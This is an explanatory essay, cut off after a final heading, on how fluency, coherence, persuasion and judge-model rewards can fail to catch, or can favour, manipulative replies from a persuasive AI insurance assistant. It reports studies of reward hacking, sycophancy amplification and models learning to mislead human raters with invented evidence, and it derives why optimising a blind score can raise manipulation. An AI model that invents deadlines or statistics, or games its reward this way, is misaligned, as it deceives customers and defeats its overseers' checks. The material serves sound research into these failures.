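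Shi and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of ethics that one statement in the two sample dialogues they print is inaccurate, and they call for more fact-checking. The users in those dialogues had rated both 5 out of 5 for consistency and for persuasiveness. Overall, the system also did better than the model it started from, with slightly lower perplexity (12.38 against 12.45), a higher average consistency rating (4.17 against 3.95) and more money given by users ($0.53 on average against $0.33). The error is small and there is no sign that it was manipulative, but it is a recorded case of a false statement getting past perplexity, a consistency check and the user's own rating.

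Coherence is harder to capture in a formula, so researchers often train a model to score it. A common method is to shuffle the sentences of well-written texts and train the model to score each original above its shuffled copy. The model can learn from this that "it" usually follows the thing it refers to, or that an answer comes after its question. But both versions make the same claims, so the training doesn't teach the model to tell whether those claims are true.

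Another method trains a model to decide whether one sentence followed another or was picked at random from elsewhere. This is easy because a random sentence is usually about a different subject. The insurer's honest and manipulative answers were written for the same context, and Shi and colleagues point out that such replies are much closer in meaning and much harder to tell apart.

### Judge models with a rubric

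A judge model can in principle score anything that a developer can describe. G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known way of using one. The developer describes the task and a criterion, such as coherence. The judge model writes its own list of steps for assessing that criterion, reads the source material and the text, and then produces a score. G-Eval does not keep only the single most likely score but averages over the possible ones:

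score = Σ p(s) × s,

where p(s) is the probability that the judge model assigns to score s. If it puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the text gets 4.4.

The formula doesn't specify what affects p(s), so the only way to find out what a judge model misses is to change texts and see how the scores respond. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation). They used GPT-4 to make 18 kinds of change to each of 1,000 texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Each change was meant to damage some qualities and leave others alone. Human annotators checked on a sample which of 11 criteria each change should affect, and judge models then scored the texts before and after the changes. The table shows some of the average drops in score when GPT-3.5 was the judge, on a scale with a maximum of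 5.

| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Invented details added | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.39 |
| Invented sentence added at the end | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
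| A statement negated | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Facts replaced by conflicting ones | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.09 |

Of these changes, invented details come closest to persuasive fabrication. In one example, a summary reports that Brian recommends certain tablets, and the altered version adds that he "has extensive experience in tech gadget reviews". Nothing in the source supports this, and it makes his advice more convincing. Invented details lowered fluency and coherence scores by only about a quarter of a point. They lowered the score by 2.17 points when the judge model, GPT-3.5, was scoring invented content specifically, so it could often notice the problem if the criterion named it.

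When the altered text contradicted its source outright, by contrast, the fluency score fell by 2.80 points, almost as far as it fell for spelling mistakes. Fluency should not have changed at all, and Hu and colleagues treat the drop as an error, an oversensitivity to conflicts between a text and its source. The error is helpful for anyone worried about manipulation, but it also means that a judge model told to rate only fluency doesn't measure only the surface of the text, because the content affects its score too.

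Relying on the leak would be unwise, though. It appeared when the text conflicted with its source, and a judge model that had never seen the insurer's terms could not detect that the false deadline conflicted with them. Even with a source, the leak was large for blatant contradictions but small for plausible additions, and a competent manipulator has little reason to contradict a document the reader can see.

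Criteria meant to cover content also had gaps. Negating a statement lowered the score for non-contradiction, the criterion designed to catch it, by only 0.61. Deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by only 0.11, which suggests it could miss an assistant leaving out the £150 excess. The coherence score was also a poor measure of coherence, since reordering a text's sentences lowered it by only 0.15.

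The confusion persisted in more capable judge models. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering a score when it should, but worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically to grade text, did worst on both counts. Hu and colleagues also tried telling the judge models to consider only the stated criterion, to list errors before scoring, or to check their first assessment. None of these methods had a generally significant effect.

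These results come from 2024 judge models scoring English texts of a few hundred words. Current models are far more capable and may well catch more, so the figures are more useful for deciding what to test in a current judge model than for estimating how it will do. The texts were also not persuasive messages, so nobody was trying to get a false claim past the judge.

### A persuasive insurance assistant

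Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use the same measures together in *PersuaRL*. They built a dataset of 1,931 conversations about motor insurance and used it to train small language models to persuade customers. Trained annotators wrote the first 50 conversations, and experts checked the agent's lines for accuracy. GPT-4o then drafted the rest, which annotators reviewed and filtered.

In PersuaRL, a small model (the selector) chooses which of four specialist models to consult for each customer message. One suggests a persuasion strategy, and the others identify the customer's intention, the important insurance terms and the customer's mood. Another model, the generator, uses their output to write the reply. Reinforcement learning trains only the selector. The generator learns by imitating replies in the dataset, and Kirti and colleagues argue that this limits how much it can exploit flaws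 in the reward.

The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

- Strategy match (weight 0.15) measures how closely the reply's embedding resembles those of typical messages for the strategy that a classifier infers from the customer's words.
- Intent match (0.15) does the same for the customer's intention, such as asking about the price.
- Context (0.20) is the BERTScore between the reply and the conversation, with the latest customer message counting double: (BS(conversation, reply) + 2 × BS(message, reply)) / 3.
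- Non-repetition (0.15) is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity between the reply and the previous one.
- The judge term (0.35) is a score from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, negotiation and engagement, from a later version of Prometheus.

There are also small penalties for consulting too many specialists, or the same ones too often.

No term compares a claim with a policy document. The judge model's written instructions come closest to covering truth, because they reserve the lowest score for replies that are irrelevant, nonsensical or harmful, or that use "trust-breaking language". A judge might well give a crude lie that score, but the instructions don't include the insurer's policy terms, which the judge would need to catch a subtler lie.

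The higher scores depend on how well the reply sells. A reply that identifies the customer's need but "only lists facts" gets a 3. A reply gets a 5 if it is emotionally intelligent, builds confidence and "reframes the product as essential". The insurer's honest answer about accidental damage cover would probably get a 3. These criteria are reasonable for scoring salesmanship, which is their purpose, but they mean that the largest single part of the reward can favour a reply that makes optional cover sound essential over one that sets out the policy terms.

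Kirti and colleagues tried nine combinations of weights on the Qwen 2.5 3B model and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, 3.91723, which gave the judge term a weight of 0.35. The runner-up scored 3.91726 and gave the judge term a weight of 0.20. A difference of 0.00003 is a very weak basis for the choice. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't show which weighting would treat customers better.

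The evaluation used overlap measures, a second judge model and human raters with expertise in insurance dialogue, who scored a 30% sample of the test set. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B, first after ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset and then with PersuaRL.

| Measure | Fine-tuning only | PersuaRL |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.339 | 0.398 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| METEOR (another overlap measure) | 0.232 | 0.276 |
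| BERTScore | 0.742 | 0.771 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Judge model: use of persuasion strategies (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.95 |
| Human rating: fluency (1–5) | 3.11 | 4.12 |
| Human rating: engagingness | 2.94 | 4.51 |
| Human rating: persuasive effectiveness | 2.46 | 4.36 |
| Human rating: strategy appropriateness | 2.88 | 4.29 |
| Human rating: handling of resistance | 3.38 | 4.46 |

The 0.047 gain in ROUGE-1 amounts to two or three more matching words per reply, since agents' replies in the test set average 57 words. A false price or a missing "not" would lower the score by less than half of that gain.

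ROUGE-1 also depends heavily on how closely a model matches the style of the reference replies. A small model that had learned to write like them scored 0.631, while GPT-5, a far more capable model with no training on the dataset, scored 0.232. This gap is not evidence that GPT-5 knows less about insurance or that the small model's claims are right.

The second judge, a GPT-based model, scores how well the agent uses persuasion strategies. It gives a 5 for two or more well-executed strategies and a 1 for a purely informational reply. One strategy is logical appeal, which means using facts, specifications and rational arguments, but the instructions do not cover whether the facts are real. The insurer's invented statistic that 68% of homes in the street had made claims would pass as a logical appeal. It might also count as a second strategy, since the list includes appeals to a product's popularity.

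The human ratings come closer to what a customer would care about. A high mark for persuasive effectiveness requires clear reasoning and compelling evidence, and a high mark for handling resistance requires the assistant to acknowledge the customer's concerns without becoming confrontational or dismissive. These criteria would catch some open bullying. But an invented statistic can be compelling evidence to someone who can't check it. There was no rating for accuracy, so an expert who spotted a false claim could at most have marked the reply down on another rating.

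One of the printed examples gives a sense of what the scores reward. A customer with a new Tesla asks what makes the "premium" protection premium. The fine-tuned model's reply lists accident cover, roadside assistance and protection for passengers. PersuaRL's reply gives a similar list and adds a promise of "total confidence" and a claim that the customer's car and loved ones will be "fully shielded". Neither reply mentions a limit, an exclusion or an excess. Whether "fully shielded" is sales talk or a false statement depends on the policy, which the example doesn't include.

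Average scores can also hide plainer failures. When Kirti and colleagues tried PersuaRL on conversations about holiday packages, the Llama version's ROUGE-1 rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.278, although its BERTScore fell. In an example from their error analysis, a user asks what facilities a beach resort has, and PersuaRL offers "comprehensive coverage options" for the stay. Someone had to read the replies to explain what had gone wrong.

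Nothing in this work shows that PersuaRL manipulates customers. Kirti and colleagues describe persuasion as supporting a decision rather than enforcing one, reject coercive or repetitive pressure, and stress factual accuracy. They also say they never tested the system on real customers, so its effect on what people buy is unknown. But their safeguards apply mostly to the data, and a model can make claims that its training data did not contain. Persuasive effectiveness rose from 2.46 to 4.36, but the table could look much the same whether the assistant had learned to explain cover more clearly or to invent deadlines. The experts who checked the first 50 conversations could have told which had happened by checking a sample of the finished system's replies against a real policy.

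## Why can optimising a blind score increase manipulation?

A score that can't detect manipulation still rewards it when manipulative replies tend to score higher than honest ones, for whatever reason. This follows from a short calculation of how reward training changes a model's mix of replies.

### How a reward changes the mix

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the assistant gives reply y to some question before reward training. If developers trained for the score and nothing else, the assistant might end up repeating whichever reply scores highest, which is sometimes nonsense that exploits a flaw in the scorer. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

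KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

which is zero when the new model π behaves exactly like the old one and grows as they drift apart. The aim of training is then to find the π that maximises

(average of S under π) − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀).

Here S(y) is the score and β is the pressure to raise it. When β is small, the model stays close to where it started. (Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.)

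The appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the proof adds a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiates with respect to each π(y) and sets the result to zero:

S(y) − (1/β) × ( ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × exp(βS(y)) / Z,

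where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the replies the model already gave. Each extra point of score multiplies a reply's weight by e^β, and two replies with the same score keep the ratio they started with, even if one is a lie.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the score as the evidence. On that reading, a high score counts in a reply's favour regardless of what produced the score.

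Now let m(y) be 1 if a reply is manipulative and 0 if it isn't, so that the average of m is M, the share of manipulative replies. Differentiating M with respect to β gives the average of m × S minus the average of m times the average of S. That is the definition of a covariance, so

dM/dβ = Cov(m, S),

taken over the replies the model gives at the current pressure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any behaviour that one can label. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, meaning training against a reward model.) Because m is either 0 or 1, the covariance can also be written as

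Cov(m, S) = M(1 − M) × (average score of manipulative replies − average score of honest replies).

The gap between the two averages determines whether the share of manipulative replies rises or falls. Because of the factor M(1 − M), this share changes slowly at first if the model almost never manipulates, but this gives limited protection. If 1 reply in 1,000 is initially manipulative and manipulation adds one point to the score, the share reaches 13% at β = 5.

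If the gap is zero, light pressure leaves manipulation unchanged "to first order", but strong pressure can still change it. Suppose every honest reply scores 4, while half of the manipulative replies score 3 and half score 5. The averages are equal, but a 30% share of manipulation grows to 40% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 2, because the highest-scoring replies are all manipulative. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few honest replies with very high scores turn an early rise in bad behaviour into a fall.

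The calculation assumes that training finds the exact optimum, but real training only approximates it. Shapira and colleagues tested the calculation's main prediction on sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write N candidate replies and kept the one with the highest reward, which applies similar pressure without any training. As N grew, agreement with the false belief rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although sycophancy towards a customer is a milder fault than inventing a deadline.

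### Four replies and three rewards

An invented example makes the formula concrete. Suppose the insurance assistant has four types of reply, with these starting shares and scores:

| Reply | Starting share | Form score | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest | 35% | 3 | 2 |
| Polished honest | 35% | 5 | 3 |
| Polished manipulative | 15% | 5 | 4 |
| Clumsy manipulative | 15% | 3 | 3 |

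At the start, 30% of replies are manipulative. If the insurer rewards form alone with β = 1, each polished reply gets a weight of e⁵ (about 148.4) and every other reply gets e³ (about 20.1). The honest replies total 0.35 × (20.1 + 148.4) = 59.0 and the manipulative ones 0.15 × (148.4 + 20.1) = 25.3. The manipulative share is still 25.3 / (59.0 + 25.3) = 30%.

If the insurer rewards the sum of both scores, the four replies earn 5, 8, 9 and 6, and the same arithmetic gives 54%.

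| Reward (β = 1) | Manipulative share | Average form score | Average persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Form only | 30% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion only | 54% | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Form and persuasion | 54% | 4.9 | 3.5 |

Manipulation rises to 54% whether or not the reward includes the form score, so the persuasion score causes the whole increase. But a developer who watched only the form score would see it rise from 4.0 to 4.9 and might conclude that training had gone well. The form score also rises to 4.8 in the harmless run, where it is the only reward, so it hardly distinguishes that run from the harmful one.

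Form is harmless here only because I made polish equally common in honest and manipulative replies.

If two-thirds of the manipulative replies were polished instead of half, rewarding form alone would raise manipulation from 30% to 35%. If instead the honest replies were more polished, with 45% of all starting replies honest and polished and 25% honest and plain, manipulation would fall to 26%. The effect of a fluency reward therefore depends on how the starting model writes as well as on what the score measures.

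### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target, and the four replies are an example. Suppose the insurer's real goal is the combined score minus 5 points for every manipulative reply.

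| Pressure β | Combined score | Form score | Manipulative share | Real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 30% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 41% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 54% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 76% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 90% | 4.4 |

The real goal improves at first and then gets worse, while the combined score keeps rising. The covariance formula gives the goal's rate of change as Var(S) − 5 × Cov(m, S), where Var(S) is the variance of the combined score. At the start, half the replies are unpolished, so the variance is large and replacing them with polished ones improves the real goal. Once nearly every reply is polished, more manipulation is almost the only way left to raise the score.

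Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. This is called over-optimisation. The result suggests stopping training near the peak of the large model's score.

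Stopping early helps less when the reward doesn't measure the fault at all. In the table, manipulation has already risen from 30% to 41% by the time the real goal is close to its best. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of models that answer medical questions using retrieved evidence, reports a similar pattern in real training. When the reward depended only on the outcome, accuracy rose throughout training while faithfulness to the evidence steadily fell. Ratings for correctness, relevance and consistency rose by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.78, while the rating for factual support fell by 0.43. The composite score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so anyone looking only at that score would have missed the problem.

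### Where a positive correlation could come from

The best-supported source is a persuasion term in the reward. Wei and colleagues measured something close to the covariance in their courtroom game, using 8,800 exchanges. They controlled for the case, the prompt and the prosecutor model, then correlated each of their 42 strategies with the juror model's final belief in guilt. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, and they also grew most when the team trained on belief shift.

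Some honest strategies, including logical appeal, also had positive correlations, so the reward was not specific to manipulation. The same model played the juror and labelled the strategies, so its quirks could have affected both of the variables being correlated. Human jurors might also respond differently from a model.

A persuasion term can also enter under another name, as with the judge term in PersuaRL's reward.

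Raters who mistake polish for truth are a less certain source of manipulation. A rater who can't tell that a deadline is false gives no extra credit for its being false. If raters judge accuracy by polish, their accuracy rating measures form a second time, and manipulation in the four-reply example stays at 30%. Adding a rating that tracked accuracy and gave honest replies one extra point to the form reward would have cut manipulation to 14%. The raters' mistake therefore deprives the insurer of a safeguard, but it creates an incentive to manipulate only if the false material itself raises the score, as the claim about 68% of homes might.

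Raters seem to reward agreement, a related bias. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception.

Raters who catch only crude manipulation could also produce a positive correlation. A common type of reward model sets the difference between two replies' scores to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters prefer the first. Suppose that raters prefer subtle manipulation to an honest reply 70% of the time and blatant manipulation only 2% of the time. If honest replies score 0, the subtle ones score 0.85 and the blatant ones −3.89. With four subtle replies for every blatant one, manipulation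 has a slightly lower average score than honesty. But training soon removes the blatant replies, and by β = 1 the manipulative share has grown from 30% to 44%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Leaving inconvenient facts out of a smooth story may raise its score, but this is still a conjecture. The £150 excess interrupts a message that is building towards a sale. However, when Hu and colleagues deleted a sentence from each text, coherence scores fell slightly. They didn't choose the sentences for being inconvenient, so the result is only weak evidence that leaving such facts out doesn't raise the score.

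A fluency score might also reward confident wording, though this too is conjecture. "You will be covered" may well sound more fluent than "you will probably be covered, depending on the cause". *MedAgent-R1* offers little support for this, because its rating for avoiding overclaiming worsened by only 0.10 under the outcome reward, which was not a reward for tone.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

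Lies can be hard to keep up. A customer who hears that a price ends at midnight may come back the next day and ask why it hasn't changed. An honest assistant can explain the pricing policy, but one that invented the deadline has to invent something else or contradict itself. A coherence score that covered the whole exchange might penalise the contradiction, which would make the covariance between the score and manipulation negative.

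*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory that lends this some support. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's answers to many questions, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The theory links coherence to accuracy when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the truth well. In preliminary experiments, coherence-based measures were better proxies for truthfulness than a judge model.

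This is coherence across answers, though, and most fluency and coherence scores are calculated from a single text. The condition about the model's expectations is also unlikely to hold for one insurer's renewal terms. An assistant that gave every customer the same false deadline could be coherent both within each answer and across answers.

The other argument is that more capable models may write honest text that is as polished as manipulative text. If every reply scored 5 for form, the form score would have zero covariance with manipulation, so rewarding it would change nothing. This seems plausible for current models, but it is also a conjecture.

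*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that good writing and faithfulness can improve together. Its reward gave credit for writing only when a reward model found no unsupported claims in the reply. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%, while the share of answers with unsupported claims on a question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same reward model supplied the training signal and judged the answers, and the team ran each experiment only once.

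Neither argument helps much if the reward includes persuasion. Honest and manipulative replies could be equally polished and still differ in how many customers they persuade.

### Has anyone rewarded fluency alone?

No published experiment appears to reward a model only for fluency or coherence and then measure manipulation, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in an appendix. The claim that rewarding fluency can increase manipulation therefore has no direct evidence for or against it.

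Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did the training half of such an experiment in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*. They rewarded a model for whether neighbouring sentences fitted together and whether the whole paragraph did. They reported more coherent text, but they worked with TripAdvisor and Yelp reviews, which are poorly suited to studying manipulation because a generated review of a hotel stay that never happened has no facts to misrepresent.

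*Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) used a more suitable task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote essays and a much larger model scored them from 0 to 5 for logical flow, organisation and balance. The reward was the average of the three scores, minus a penalty for essays that were too short. Kim and colleagues report that training made the essays clearer and better organised. Researchers could use the same set-up to test the fluency claim by prompting for persuasive essays based on a fixed set of facts, then counting false claims and pressure tactics before and after training.

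Yu and colleagues come closest to testing whether rewarding fluency increases manipulation. They trained one comparison model on 3,000 creative-writing prompts with the writing reward alone, and their tests measure unsupported claims in summaries and answers. But the writing reward also covers helpfulness and relevance, and an unsupported claim in a summary need not be an attempt to influence anyone. A rise in such claims would therefore suggest, but not establish, that rewarding fluency increases manipulation.

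A developer could get a first indication of this risk before any training. The insurer could collect several hundred replies from its assistant, have staff check each against the policy, and compare the average fluency scores of the honest and manipulative replies. The covariance formula implies that light training on fluency would push the assistant towards whichever group scores higher. To see what heavier training might favour, staff could also check whether manipulation is more common in the highest-scoring tenth of replies than in the rest.

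## Do human raters and model judges notice what the scores miss?

A developer who distrusts an automatic score can ask people or a capable language model to judge the text. Experiments since 2023 suggest that these judges often overlook problems that a fluency score doesn't reflect, such as a false deadline, partly because checking a claim takes more effort than reacting to how it is written.

### Early experiments with planted errors

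Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others were accurate but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were false facts or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

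Wu and Aji showed the answers in pairs to 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries (the "experts"), and two judge models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If answers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as half. The table applies this formula to the published ratings. It gives the expected score of a correct 100-word answer against various others, so 50% would mean that the judges had no preference.

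| The other answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Grammar mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

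The top row is closest to the insurer's false deadline, because both answers are fluent and differ by one false detail. None of the judges penalised that detail much. The crowd workers penalised short answers more than answers with several major errors. GPT-4 nearly always rejected answers with major errors, but it penalised bad grammar just as heavily.

With the usual conversion, ln(p / (1 − p)), a reward model trained on the crowd's choices would score a true answer about 0.1 points higher than the same answer with one false detail. It would score a long answer about 0.7 points higher than a correct answer half its length. An assistant with nothing true left to add could therefore raise its score by inventing details, provided that the reward model treated the extra length the same way.

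Confident wording also affects how people judge accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different instructions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers who couldn't see the instructions marked the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts to estimate the true error rates.

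The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive texts. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any special instruction, but the crowd workers thought the cautious texts contained more.

A separate group rated overall quality, and its ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the texts seemed. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness raised the ratings; good answers may simply sound more assured. They also found that a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to score a confident reply higher than "I don't know whether that price has an end date".

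Model judges also gave style too much weight. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test in which a judge model compares a system's answers with those of an older model. They asked four judge models for an overall verdict and separate ones on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the systems tested, the style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness.

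Those correlations don't establish that the judges ignored correctness, because a better system may well do better on both. In a more telling test, the researchers altered the highest-scoring system's answers. Reversing one important fact in each answer lowered the system's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone with the facts intact lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the false fact only one, but the false fact is the change that would cost a customer money.

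The judge in that test was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so these percentages are not estimates for current judge models. The same applies to the GPT-4 column in the table.

### Seeming persuasive and winning the argument

In 2026 experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, readers' suspicion of their partner had almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive a debater seems with how often it wins under formal rules.

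Researchers built a debating platform called PERSUASIO and ran 192 debates on government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine configurations of three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated in a plain version, as a team of agents with separate jobs, and as a team that could also draw on a database of political arguments. In the teams, some agents proposed sentences and another picked the most persuasive.

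The rules come from a theory of persuasive dialogue that Prakken published in 2006. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, question a claim, concede or retract. The platform records each side's commitments. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or by withdrawing its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

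To measure how persuasive the debaters seemed, the team paired excerpts of four turns from different debates and asked which speaker argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, for a total of 9,702 judgements. The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these judgements and another to the debate results. The model gives each debater i a strength θᵢ such that

probability that i beats j = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)),

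and ranking the debaters by θ puts both measures in the same form.

The nine model configurations took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. The student who came first in the formal ranking was only 15th on that measure. Students held five of the top ten places in the formal ranking. (The paper's text gives six, but its published ranking lists five.)

For all three models, the version with a database seemed more persuasive than the other two versions but ranked below the plain version under the formal rules. GPT-4o with the database ranked first of the 22 debaters for perceived persuasiveness and 13th under the formal rules.

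The reliability of the formal ranking is doubtful. The students filled only 60 places in the debates, fewer than five each, so one or two results could change a student's rank substantially. Mistral Medium never debated a person. More seriously, a model lost only if it judged that it had made a losing move. Some models may concede too readily, and an assistant trained to be agreeable could lose a debate in which it had the better case. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral judge.

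The two rankings disagree on the order of about 38% of pairs of debaters, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. There were no significance tests, so some of the disagreement could be noise. Some could also arise because the raters saw only four turns, while the formal result depended on the whole debate.

The ranking for perceived persuasiveness is more reliable. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters produced nearly the same overall ranking, even though individual raters agreed little about any given pair (Krippendorff's α was 0.188, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The three models were already old by 2026, so their exact ranks matter less than the difference between the two measures.

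A debater can also win a formal debate without being truthful. The rules allow a debater to answer "why?" with an invented statistic, and the platform records it as a reason unless the opponent challenges it. PERSUASIO shows that people's sense of who argued well is a poor guide to who could defend a position, but it did not measure manipulation by either side.

### Can training make raters worse at their job?

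Raters who already miss errors would become even less reliable if training a model on their judgements taught it to make its errors harder to spot.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests.

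People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' work became barely more correct. The clearest measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right. The team calculated it only on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

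| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers' comments help explain the change. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Before training, it might also begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which helped readers spot the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and coherent, so readers lost that clue. In one case, it made up a quotation full of economic figures, and a reader agreed with the answer because of them.

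This is weaker evidence against ordinary training on human feedback than it looks, because the set-up was unusual. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report what they consider major bugs in the study's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, at least 86% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

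Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and retrained a model against the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%.

They then put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why the original model got worse. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. In the programming task, the code cut short roughly a third of the prompts, a milder version of the same fault.

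The original team defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation, although their paper doesn't mention it. Developers normally try to give a reward model enough information to identify correct answers, so the question-answering results are weak evidence about ordinary training.

These results are better evidence about rewards that cannot check facts, which is closer to the situation of the insurer's assistant. A reward model that never sees the passage can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. After a model was trained against such a reward model, readers accepted many more of its wrong answers, even though they had the passage. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. None of this isolates the effect of fluency, because the reward models had learned from people's judgements of whole answers and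 arguments.

### Fake citations and the look of being sourced

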